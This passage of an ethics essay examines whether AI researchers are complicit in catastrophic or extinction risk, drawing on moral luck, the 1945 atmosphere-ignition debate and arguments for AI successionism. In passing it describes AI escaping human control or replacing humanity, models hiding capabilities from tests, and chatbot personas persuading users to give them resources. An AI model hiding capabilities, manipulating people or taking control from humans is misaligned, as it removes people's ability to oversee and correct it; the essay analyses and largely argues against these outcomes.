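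The ordinary-use defense is very strong for AI, since the same models write software, answer medical questions and help with homework. The old cases apply fairly well when the danger is a customer who wants a biological weapon, and much then depends on what the company knew about that customer. They apply badly when the danger is the model itself. The SS had to divert Zyklon B from its ordinary use, and a careful supplier could have refused to sell to them. Screening customers would not help with a model that escapes its makers' control, because it could do harm without a malicious customer. Researchers should instead look for requests that the ordinary use doesn't explain, like the one for prussic acid detectors. An example would be an instruction to remove a safeguard that no honest customer has complained about.

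Sehm broke no law that anyone enforced when he burned his note, and he might have been killed in Germany in 1942 for showing it to the wrong person. A researcher who finds something alarming in her company's files today may risk her job, her shares and perhaps a lawsuit by disclosing it. Those are serious risks, but they give her much less reason than Sehm had to destroy a record of what she found.

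## Does blame depend on whether the catastrophe happens?

The courts that tried the sellers of Zyklon B knew what the gas had done, but we have to judge AI researchers before we know whether their work will cause harm. Suppose a researcher helps release a model that might kill millions of people, and it never hurts anyone. She may seem less blameworthy than if it had killed them, even though she would have done the same work.

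Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it famous in a pair of 1976 papers. Williams expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction in terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). We normally assume people are responsible only for what they can control. Introduction to Ethics' *Responsibility and Moral Luck* calls this the control principle. But suppose two men shoot at their enemies with equal skill and malice. One kills his enemy, but a bird flies into the path of the other's bullet. We call only the first man a murderer, although neither of them controlled the bird.

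Nagel distinguished several kinds of luck, and three of them matter for researchers:

- **Outcome:** how an action turns out, such as whether a dangerous model harms anyone.
- **Circumstance:** which choices a person faces, such as whether a frontier lab ever offers her a job.
- **Character:** what she is like, such as whether hard puzzles absorb her so completely that she forgets what they are for.

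Nagel also discussed luck in the earlier causes of everything we do, which belongs to the debate about free will. He thought that if we excused people for everything they don't control, we would have almost nothing left to blame them for. But he was also unwilling to give up the control principle, and he left the problem unsolved.

Williams gave outcomes more weight. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. A lab's founder might say the same about building superintelligence. But Williams admitted that even a successful Gauguin might have no justification to offer the people he had wronged. The founder would be gambling with everyone else's lives as well as her own, so she needs to be able to justify the gamble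 to them before she starts.

### Two labs take the same risk

Suppose two labs, North and South, build similar models. Both run the same tests, see the same warning signs and release their models anyway, each taking a 5 percent risk of killing a million people. North's model kills a million people and South's does no harm. There is a simple argument that their staff deserve equal blame:

1. People deserve blame only for what they can control.
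2. The staff of both labs controlled the same things, such as how long to test and whether to release.
3. They made the same choices with the same information and motives.
4. So they deserve the same blame.

This is hard to accept when we imagine a million deaths. Part of the reason may be that a disaster is usually evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all labs are careful and run a 1 percent risk of disaster, while the other half are careless and run a 9 percent risk. If we know only that a lab has caused a disaster, the probability that it was careless rises from 50 percent to 90 percent. If its release goes well, the probability falls only to 48 percent. So in real life we would have good reason to think worse of North. But here we already know that the labs were equally reckless, so we learn nothing new about them from the disaster.

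Williams suggested another explanation. A truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret. A bystander won't feel terrible in the same way, and we would think less of the driver if he didn't. North's researchers should feel something like agent-regret, and they owe the survivors help and a full account of what happened. South's researchers have no victims to help. The two groups should therefore act very differently afterward, but this doesn't show that one group behaved worse.

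The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. On his view, North's staff are responsible for more than South's, because they are responsible for a million deaths as well as the gamble, but they are not more to blame. This seems right, because it lets us say that North's researchers helped to kill people and South's didn't, without giving South's researchers credit for their luck.

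Blaming North and South equally could mean blaming North less than we were inclined to or blaming South more. We should blame South a great deal more than people usually blame a company whose product has hurt nobody, because both labs knew about the warning signs and a 5 percent risk of killing a million people means 50,000 expected deaths.

### When nobody is left to blame anyone

Shortly before the first atomic test in July 1945, a man at Los Alamos asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check some arithmetic on the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found no mistake but pointed out that nobody had measured some of the physical quantities at the energies that mattered. The man replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. Hamming paced the corridor, wondering what he had got involved in, until a friend told him, "Never mind,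 Hamming, no one will ever blame you."

Hamming's friend was right that nobody would blame him. There would have been nobody left to do it if the atmosphere had burned, and nothing obvious to blame him for if it hadn't. But a person can be to blame without anyone blaming them, as a man would be if he murdered the only other person on an island.

Survivors can also learn very little from surviving. Suppose the disaster in the example of careful and careless labs is now extinction, and a lab has made ten releases without causing it. The probability that the lab is careless is still about 30 percent. A careless lab would have had a 61 percent chance of killing everyone by then, so relying on a lab's record to find out whether it is careful is extremely dangerous.

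The risks also accumulate. If each release carries a separate 5 percent risk of extinction, humanity will more likely than not be extinct after 14 releases. After the thirteenth, the labs could still say that no release had caused a catastrophe. So blame can only do good if we assign it for taking the risk, while people can still change their minds.

A 5 percent risk is not extreme by industry standards. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton. These estimates cover the danger from AI in general, not from one lab's next model, and Hinton called any such number "just making a wild guess." Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, thinks extinction from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

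### Is a risk wrong if it never does any harm?

If gambling with catastrophe were wrong only when the catastrophe happened, researchers at a lab that took the gamble would be complicit in wrongdoing only if disaster struck. Philosophers discuss such cases as "pure risk", meaning risk that never turns into harm. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out.

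Nearly everyone thinks the man acted wrongly, but it is harder to say why. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, since people have an interest in avoiding it. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is itself a harm, and the stranger does seem to wake up as well off as if the man had stayed at home. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong people without hurting them, because it takes away some of their safe options. On this view, the man wronged the stranger by taking away, without his knowing it, the option of sleeping safely in his own bed that night.

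Oberdiek's explanation suits extinction well, because nobody can move somewhere safer. But we can't have a right never to be exposed to any risk, or nobody could drive a car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that others may override the right if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed to it. Drivers endanger me, but I also drive, or at least eat food that arrives by truck. Similarly, AI companies can say that everyone will benefit from their models. But they would still have to show that the arrangement is fair. A researcher who earns millions from it gains far more than a farmer who has never used a chatbot but could also die.

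The mathematician Olle Häggström applies this sort of thinking to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines taking a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5 and finds three differences: nobody can reliably estimate the risk of releasing the model, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three are reasons for Altman to be even more cautious than the driver. The higher stakes support that conclusion less clearly, because a useful model could also do much more good than saving five minutes on a taxi ride.

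Some risks are too small to matter, and Häggström wouldn't object to a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but warns against applying one to each AI release separately. If each carried a 2 percent risk, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not.

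Häggström also considers whether companies need our consent to put us at risk. If everyone could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affected many people, but without that veto, some people will be exposed to risks they never accepted. He therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it. An election in one country would still leave most of the people at risk without a vote.

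Whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-5 depends on what the company had good reason to believe at the time, not on what happened or was learned later. Humanity survived the release, and the risk was probably tiny all along, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios describes it, concluded that even today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. In a paper dated the day before the release, Häggström argues that developers must show beforehand that the risk is small. He thinks their tests can't do this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a clever model might hide what it can do.

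Legally, whether someone was reckless depends on what they knew about the risk. The Model Penal Code requires that the person be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that disregarding it be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code considers the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so a small chance of a terrible harm can count for more than the same chance of a minor one. It also has an offense of reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The Code presumes danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if they believe the gun is unloaded.

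But the law still makes punishment depend heavily on outcomes. Under the Model Penal Code, reckless endangerment is a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison, while recklessly killing someone can bring ten. In England, dangerous driving carries at most two years, but it can bring a life sentence if somebody dies. Courts may need this rule to limit punishment, since they could hardly imprison every dangerous driver for life. It works badly for extinction, because no court would be left to impose the longer sentence. A researcher who recklessly endangered eight billion people without harming anyone would have committed the same misdemeanor as someone who endangered one person, though a prosecutor could perhaps bring more than one charge.

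### The fear of setting fire to the air

The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb are the best historical example of people who had to decide whether to risk humanity's survival. In Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion heated the air around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculation and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview (Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

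Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post from August 2026, explains it in detail. In outline, the three physicists reasoned like this:

1. Wherever the physics is uncertain, exaggerate the danger. Assume, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. Later measurements suggest that this at least doubled the true rate.
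2. Calculate how fast the fusion would heat the air.
3. Calculate how fast the hot air would lose energy. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.
4. Divide the loss by the gain. The fire can spread only if the result is below 1. At lower temperatures it is in the thousands, and it never falls below about 1.6.
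5. Check whether a bomb could reach the temperature where the margin is so thin. It would have to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to many billions of degrees, and the bomb in the first test had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed.

The margin of 1.6 made the physicists uncomfortable, but the fifth step makes it much less worrying. They still concluded that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations, and that further work was "highly desirable".

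Häggström quotes that ending and says the project went ahead with the test despite the remaining doubt. This gets the order wrong, because LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the test. The scientists had relied on earlier calculations by Bethe, Konopinski and others, which Bethe said had settled the matter, though he may have overstated how settled it was. Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan printed, suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concerns of 1945. Soon after the war, according to *Time*, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was calling it impossible.

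Enrico Fermi may have been less sure than Bethe. *When Scientists Gambled* (2018) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as writing that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. Jason Matheny, then director of the research center CSET, mentions an account in which Fermi put the risk as high as 10 percent. But Matheny also says that physicists did the calculations only after the test, which contradicts Bethe, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure. Fermi did take bets on the day of the test about whether the atmosphere would ignite, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

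The most famous number comes from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he had told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the earth above about "three in one million", but it came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

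There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations. LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost and doesn't give a probability. When a later article used Compton's figure, Bethe wrote in reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities".

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, which either can burn or can't. But people can be unsure about something that is impossible, and they have to act on what they have reason to believe. The atmosphere turned out to be like an unloaded gun. If the man with the revolver had picked up an empty one by mistake, he would still have been reckless to pull the trigger, but not if he had carefully checked that it was empty.

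So the people who went ahead with the test may differ in culpability. Bethe had done the calculation and was certain, so he wasn't gambling with humanity by taking part. If Buck's story is true, Compton knowingly accepted a risk of nearly three in a million, or about 7,000 expected deaths among the people then alive. According to Nautilus, fear of a German bomb persuaded him and Oppenheimer to press ahead. That was a serious reason in 1942, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Hamming had spotted a gap in the argument that he couldn't fill himself. He was entitled to rely on physicists who knew more, but he could have asked one of them how much the missing measurements mattered.

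James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw a much bigger and longer flash than he had expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. He had apparently come to watch the test without being quite sure that this couldn't happen.

AI researchers sometimes compare themselves with these scientists. In a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project scientists had thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but tested it anyway, and he feared that an arms race with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI. The August 2026 post objects that the physicists had ruled out the danger with reasonable certainty before the test. If so, the comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should, because the physicists could check a specific fear against a well-understood theory, using deliberately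 pessimistic assumptions, and nobody can do that calculation for a superintelligent AI.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, and has himself calculated it at 90 percent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. At present, any such figure depends heavily on its assumptions, but a researcher can still ask her company what level of risk would make it stop. Compton apparently had such a limit, and a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

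### People who never had to choose

Most people will never have to decide whether to help build something that might end humanity. A physicist in 1943 might have faced that decision because he happened to understand neutrons, and a machine-learning graduate in 2026 might face it because she happened to be good at the right kind of mathematics. It may seem unfair to blame them for choosing wrongly when most people never have to make the choice.

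Nagel gave the example of a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and leads a quiet life in Argentina. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Zimmerman accepts that someone who would freely have done the same wrong in other circumstances can be as blameworthy as the person who did it, even if the one who didn't act is not responsible for anything. On this view, a history teacher who would have taken a job training dangerous models if she could code may be as much to blame as the researcher who took it.

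That is hard to believe. Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck* cites a helpful distinction by the philosopher John Greco between assessing a person's moral record and assessing the person herself. The teacher may be no better a person than the researcher, and she should remember this before calling the researcher a monster. But complicity belongs to a person's record, and the teacher hasn't contributed to anything. The staff at North and South had all made their choices before luck separated them, whereas the teacher never made one. That is a reason to ignore luck in outcomes but not luck in circumstances, though some philosophers think doing so is arbitrary.

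Circumstances can also make it harder to choose well, which is a better excuse than bad luck alone. The physicist in 1943 was living through a world war, had good reason to fear a German bomb, and may not have learned what he was working on until he arrived. Secrecy also prevented him from asking outsiders for advice. The graduate can read the arguments on both sides before she applies. She can also read what her future colleagues think in "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If she says no, nobody will accuse her of helping a wartime enemy, and she can earn a good living elsewhere.

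Luck in character excuses her less than it may seem to. She didn't choose to love hard problems, but she can take precautions, as can Dan, the researcher too absorbed in his work to remember the safety report.

The researcher also had some control over her circumstances. A student who started a doctorate in machine learning in 2018 could easily have expected to spend her career improving translation software, only for the field to change after she joined. But a student who started in 2024 could have foreseen the choice she would face, because the heads of the leading labs had publicly warned about extinction the year before.

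## Can researchers be complicit when people disagree about whether replacement is wrong?

A student who foresaw in 2024 that a lab might ask her to help replace humanity could have decided that replacement would be good. If she was right, she can't be complicit in it, because complicity requires a principal wrong. Some accomplished people in the field think AI should replace us. Whether they would be to blame for helping depends on whether they are right and, if they aren't, whether their sincerity excuses them.

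### The case for worthy successors

In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, describes his podcast interview series as exploring posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a worthy successor. At a symposium he organized in New York, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than ours, we should let it. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed with him.

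Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner, reaches a similar conclusion, and the case that he and Faggella make goes roughly like this:

1. A being's value depends on its mind and not on its species or what it is made of.
2. Future AIs could have much better minds than ours.
3. So a future full of AIs could be better than a future full of people.
4. If it would be better, we should let AIs replace us.

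In a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that it would be OK if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He also said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

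Step 1 is the strongest part of the argument. Torturing a friendly alien would be wrong, and its lack of human DNA would not justify it.

Step 2 is much less certain, because nobody knows whether an AI would experience anything. If it didn't, Faggella's flame would have gone out, even in a galaxy full of brilliant machines. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit warns that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things whose value we don't yet understand. He also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. An AI might convince us that it was our moral superior only because it was good at persuasion. Some personas of an older chatbot, ChatGPT 4o, already got people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though few of us would want that chatbot to run the future.

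Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending one claim and relying on another. The claim that some form of succession might one day be good is fairly easy to defend. It is much harder to show that the succession we are likely to get would be good, and a researcher needs this second claim because she is working on her company's next model, not on an ideal successor.

Step 4 leaves out the people who are already here. They have plans, friends and children, and they wouldn't benefit from a better universe if they were dead. Sutton's comparison with children doesn't help much, because parents can usually expect to survive their children's success. Parents would also want some way to stop a child who was about to poison the town's water.

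People are also attached to humanity whether or not it is the best species available. A mother can refuse to exchange her son for a cleverer boy while agreeing that the other boy is cleverer. Some successionists regard this attachment as a prejudice. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, says he has heard people at AI conferences complain that having children makes people too committed to the human species. But parents may just be noticing what there is to lose. Attachment is a good reason not to arrange for conscious AIs to replace us, though it wouldn't entitle us to mistreat them.

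Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI succession still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Someone who wants to stay as she is, without uploading her mind to a computer, might find that future about as unwelcome as Sutton's.

The successionist argument seems to fail at step 4, and perhaps earlier. But an honest and thoughtful person could still accept it.

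### Does a sincere mistake excuse the builder?

Suppose Erik trains models for a founder who welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI. He has read both sides and believes that helping AI to replace us is the best thing he could do with his life. If he is wrong, he is morally ignorant, meaning that he knows what he is doing but not that it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people in the way that ignorance of the facts often does.

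Gideon Rosen argued in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003) that moral ignorance excuses people in the same way:

1. Someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as refusing to think about the question.
3. Either he knew that the earlier failure was wrong, or he was ignorant of that too and we have to go back further.
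4. So whenever someone is to blame, we must eventually find something he did while knowing it was wrong.

Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell when people have knowingly done wrong, so we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. He gives the example of a Hittite lord who kept slaves more than three thousand years ago, when everyone around him accepted slavery. The lord wronged his slaves terribly, but he might have had to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.

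Erik doesn't need to be a genius to see the case against replacement, because most people outside his office would explain it to him. But if he has listened to them carefully and still disagrees, Rosen's view excuses him, which would be a strange result for someone helping to end eight billion lives.

Elizabeth Harman denies step 2. In "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011), she describes a man in a Mafia family who believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's finances require it. He may have thought about this as carefully as most people think about their own morals. Harman holds that he is still to blame because he kills people without caring enough about their lives, and that his belief that he is doing right is itself a moral fault.

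On her view, Erik's reading doesn't excuse him if he has come to think that people's deaths hardly matter. Some successionists write about people with contempt. Kulveit quotes a post in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But another successionist might grieve for humanity and accept its replacement only because she cares so much about the digital minds that could follow. She seems less blameworthy than someone who despises people, even if both do the same work.

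Harman is more convincing about killing, and Rosen about harder moral questions. A person who can't see that killing everyone is wrong has missed something we expect any decent adult to see. But if people gradually chose to have fewer children until only AIs remained, it isn't obvious that anyone would have been wronged, so a researcher who is honestly mistaken about whether that would be wrong deserves much less blame.

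Kulveit doubts that successionists usually get their beliefs by careful reasoning. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. A theory on which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes. If this kind of motivated reasoning explains Erik's belief, his sincerity counts for less.

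A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that the fear of AI is just as easy to explain away, since people may enjoy feeling that they have an important secret insight. Kulveit answered that he knew of almost no philosophers who endorse the kinds of successionism he described, and that ethics is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position. The difficulty of ethics is a fair reason to distrust Erik's arguments, and it also makes his mistake more forgivable, because we blame people less for getting hard questions wrong. But if Erik knows the question is that hard, he has less excuse for acting as though he had settled it.

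### When a researcher can't decide

Fiona, who works beside Erik, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that replacing humanity would be good and a 40 percent chance that it would be a terrible wrong.

Alexander Guerrero proposes a principle for people like her in "Don't Know, Don't Kill" (2007). He argues that if you know that you don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, you are to blame for killing it unless you believe something of substantial moral importance compels you to. He also replies to Rosen that how carefully we must form a belief depends on what we will do with it. Erik might be entitled to a casual opinion about succession if he were a baker, but he needs to be much more careful if he plans to act on it by training the successor.

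Fiona accepts that people have moral status but doubts whether it would be wrong to let something better replace them. Guerrero's reason for caution applies to either kind of doubt, because either way she might be doing something gravely wrong and can avoid it by holding back. An interesting job is not a substantial enough reason to go ahead.

A successionist can apply the same principle to AIs. We don't know whether they have moral status either, so perhaps we should be slow to switch them off. That seems right, but it gives us no reason to hurry to make more of them, and Fiona wouldn't kill any people or AIs by stopping work on the successor.

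It would be more precise to multiply each possibility by its importance. If a good replacement is worth 10 and a wrongful one costs 100, the expected value of replacing humanity is:

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 100) = −34

But Erik would tell Fiona that AIs could fill the galaxy with happy minds, so a good replacement is worth at least 1,000. The expected value is then 600 − 40, or +560. People have no agreed scale for comparing a successionist's hopes with the wrong of killing people, so whichever side names the larger number wins. Guerrero's principle is less exact but harder to abuse in this way.

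Brian Weatherson thinks this approach to moral uncertainty is mistaken. In "Running Risks Morally" (2014) and later in his book *Normative Externalism*, he argues that being unsure about morality is unlike being unsure about facts. A cook who suspects that the mushrooms are poisonous throws them away because she cares about her guests. Another cook knows everything about the mushrooms and her guests, and worries only that serving the mushrooms might be against some moral rule. If she throws them away, she seems to care more about avoiding wrongdoing than about her guests, and Weatherson thinks a good person cares about the guests. He also thinks that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on how confident the person was that it was morally fine.

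This is a serious objection to treating morality as a gamble, but it doesn't help Fiona much. Many of her doubts are about facts, such as whether the AIs would be conscious and whether anybody would have to die. Weatherson agrees that she should be careful about those. She can also hold back because she cares about the people who might be harmed, which is a reason he approves of. Her caution would be self-regarding only if she mainly wanted to keep her own record clean.

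### Replacing people without their agreement

Fiona may not need to decide whether AIs would be more valuable than people. If a more talented family would enjoy my house more than I do, they still can't move in without asking me. Similarly, replacing people without their agreement could be wrong even if the successors were better:

1. Replacing humanity would take people's lives, or their control over the future, and many of them would refuse.
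2. It is wrong to take so much from people permanently when they refuse, unless this is needed to prevent something about as bad.
3. Creating better beings doesn't prevent anything about as bad.
4. So it is wrong to replace people who refuse, even with better beings.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Many in the industry favor "handover", in which people survive but an AI directs the future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports this, but describes it as extremely unpopular with the public. People who object to handover would presumably object even more to dying. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds it hard to see how handover would involve the consent of most of humanity.

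Sutton's own reasoning also supports the premise. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports four claims from one of his talks: the world has no consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass current human intelligence, and power will naturally flow to the most intelligent agents. If there is no consensus, humanity hasn't agreed to be replaced. Even if power does flow to the most intelligent agents, that doesn't show that it should.

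The argument doesn't show that a replacement people freely choose would be wrong, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. But it is hard to say what would count as agreement. A plan that killed everyone would need everyone's agreement, because a majority can't consent to the deaths of the rest. A majority might be enough to let an AI govern if voters could take the power back at the next election. An AI with permanent control would need a much stronger mandate, because future generations could never withdraw it.

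Replacement could also happen without anyone forcing it. Companies might put AIs in charge because they manage better than people, and voters might elect politicians who do whatever an AI advises, until people no longer decided anything important. No one's rights would have been clearly violated. But agreeing to each step doesn't amount to agreeing to the result, and anyone who refused might be unable to earn a living. A researcher who knows where the steps are leading can't treat a customer's decision to use an AI accountant as consent to the end of human government.

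Premise 2 faces the objection that inaction also imposes a disputed future. If we stop AI development, successionists will have to live in a world they think is worse and some sick people who might have been cured will die, though nobody asked either group. Letting anyone veto stopping would be as unworkable as letting anyone veto continuing.

The usual reply is that we can reverse a delay but not a replacement. This is true for humanity as a whole, but the delay is irreversible for a woman who dies of cancer during it. She has a real complaint, which is a reason to develop medical AI quickly if we can do it safely, but not a reason to replace humanity. She wanted to live, and an AI that outlived her would be no consolation. A successionist has a weaker complaint about the delay, because he keeps his life, his vote and the chance to persuade everyone else.

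Premise 3 is more controversial. Some philosophers think failing to create happy lives is a loss, and if AIs could live trillions of them, that loss might be larger than the loss of humanity. But nobody is deprived of those lives, since beings that never exist can't miss anything. And even people who think it good to create happy lives rarely think we may kill someone to make room for them.

Conscious AIs that already existed would be in a different position. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton warned against confining AI agents to an inferior status. If they could suffer, he would have a strong point. But that would be an argument for giving them rights, and people can have rights in a country without being entitled to replace its inhabitants.

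The heads of the leading companies publicly accept something close to premise 2. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical, just as people should drive less once self-driving cars are safer. But a passenger chooses to get into the car and can usually get out, and people may not have either option when authority is handed to AI.

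Dario Amodei denied that he supports handing control of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that people should never give up legitimate government or control over their own future just to be safer or more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a drug. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios stands by its story, and Williams doesn't believe Amodei, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from what he has written. Whoever is right, an employee can use Amodei's statement to ask what in the company's plans would allow people to take control back.

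She may have to ask more than once, because leaders' views can change. Teslo writes that Elon Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose the successionism of Google's cofounder Larry Page. Musk now says that if superintelligence reached the stars, humanity would have succeeded as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he is still concerned about safety. Superintelligence could also spread to the stars without replacing people on Earth. But someone who joined one of his companies because Musk opposed Page would have good reason to ask what he thinks now.

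### Three researchers doing the same work

Grace works with Erik and Fiona. She thinks replacing humanity would be terrible, but she likes the job. Suppose that their company is replacement-accepting, that replacement without agreement is wrong, and that the three of them contribute equally to the next model. The theories then judge them like this:

| | Erik (convinced) | Fiona (undecided) | Grace (opposed) |
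|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |
| Lepora and Goodin | Contributes and shares the purpose, but doesn't see the wrong | Contributes, suspecting a wrong | Contributes, believing it is wrong |
| Catholic theologians | Formal cooperation, though honest error may excuse him | Material cooperation, which needs a serious reason | Material cooperation, without a serious reason |
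| Rosen | Excused if he inquired properly | Perhaps excused | To blame |
| Harman | Probably to blame | Probably to blame | To blame |
| Guerrero | Must have inquired very carefully | To blame without a weighty reason | To blame |

Several of the theories imply a harsher judgment of Grace than of Erik, though most people would probably find Erik the most alarming of the three because he wants humanity replaced. Rosen looks for someone who does wrong knowingly, and Grace is the clearest example. Erik can at least say he was trying to do good, and Fiona can say she didn't know. Grace can say only that she enjoyed the work, which doesn't justify helping with something she considers terrible.

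Lepora and Goodin's factors pull in both directions, since Erik shares the founder's purpose but Grace has a better understanding of the wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each contributes 0.05. Erik's responsibility is 0.5 because he is sincerely mistaken, and his shared purpose is 8. Grace's responsibility is 0.9 and her shared purpose is 0. If the badness of the wrong is 100, the formula based on their book gives:

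- Erik: (0.5 × 100 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 8) = 6.5
- Grace: (0.9 × 100 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0) = 4.5

If we raise the badness to 1,000, Erik scores 29 and Grace scores 45. The totals are no more trustworthy than before, but the change makes sense because the worse the outcome is, the more it matters that Grace understood it and carried on.

Teslo met someone rather like Grace, a man building AI at one of the big labs who expected superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence at this point, and he feared even more that everyone might die. He may have had better reasons for staying than enjoyment. But if he was relying on inevitability, he was using the replaceability excuse for a future that he didn't want and was helping to build.

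Grace is still less dangerous than Erik in one respect. If the founder ordered the staff to remove the last safeguard, Erik might do it gladly and Grace might refuse.

Erik should also refuse more often than his philosophy suggests. If he accepts that people must agree before anyone replaces them, he can't help to replace them now, however good he thinks the successors would be. He could instead write essays arguing for succession. Fiona could move to work that doesn't bring replacement closer while she makes up her mind, and she should set a deadline for deciding, because someone who enjoys her job can stay undecided for years. Grace only needs to find another job she likes, and she can stop without changing her mind about humanity.

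## When must a researcher refuse, and who protects those who do?

Grace can stop helping to build humanity's successor by resigning. If she wants to keep her job but turns down a single assignment, her company may be legally free to fire her, even if it would be wrong for her to accept.

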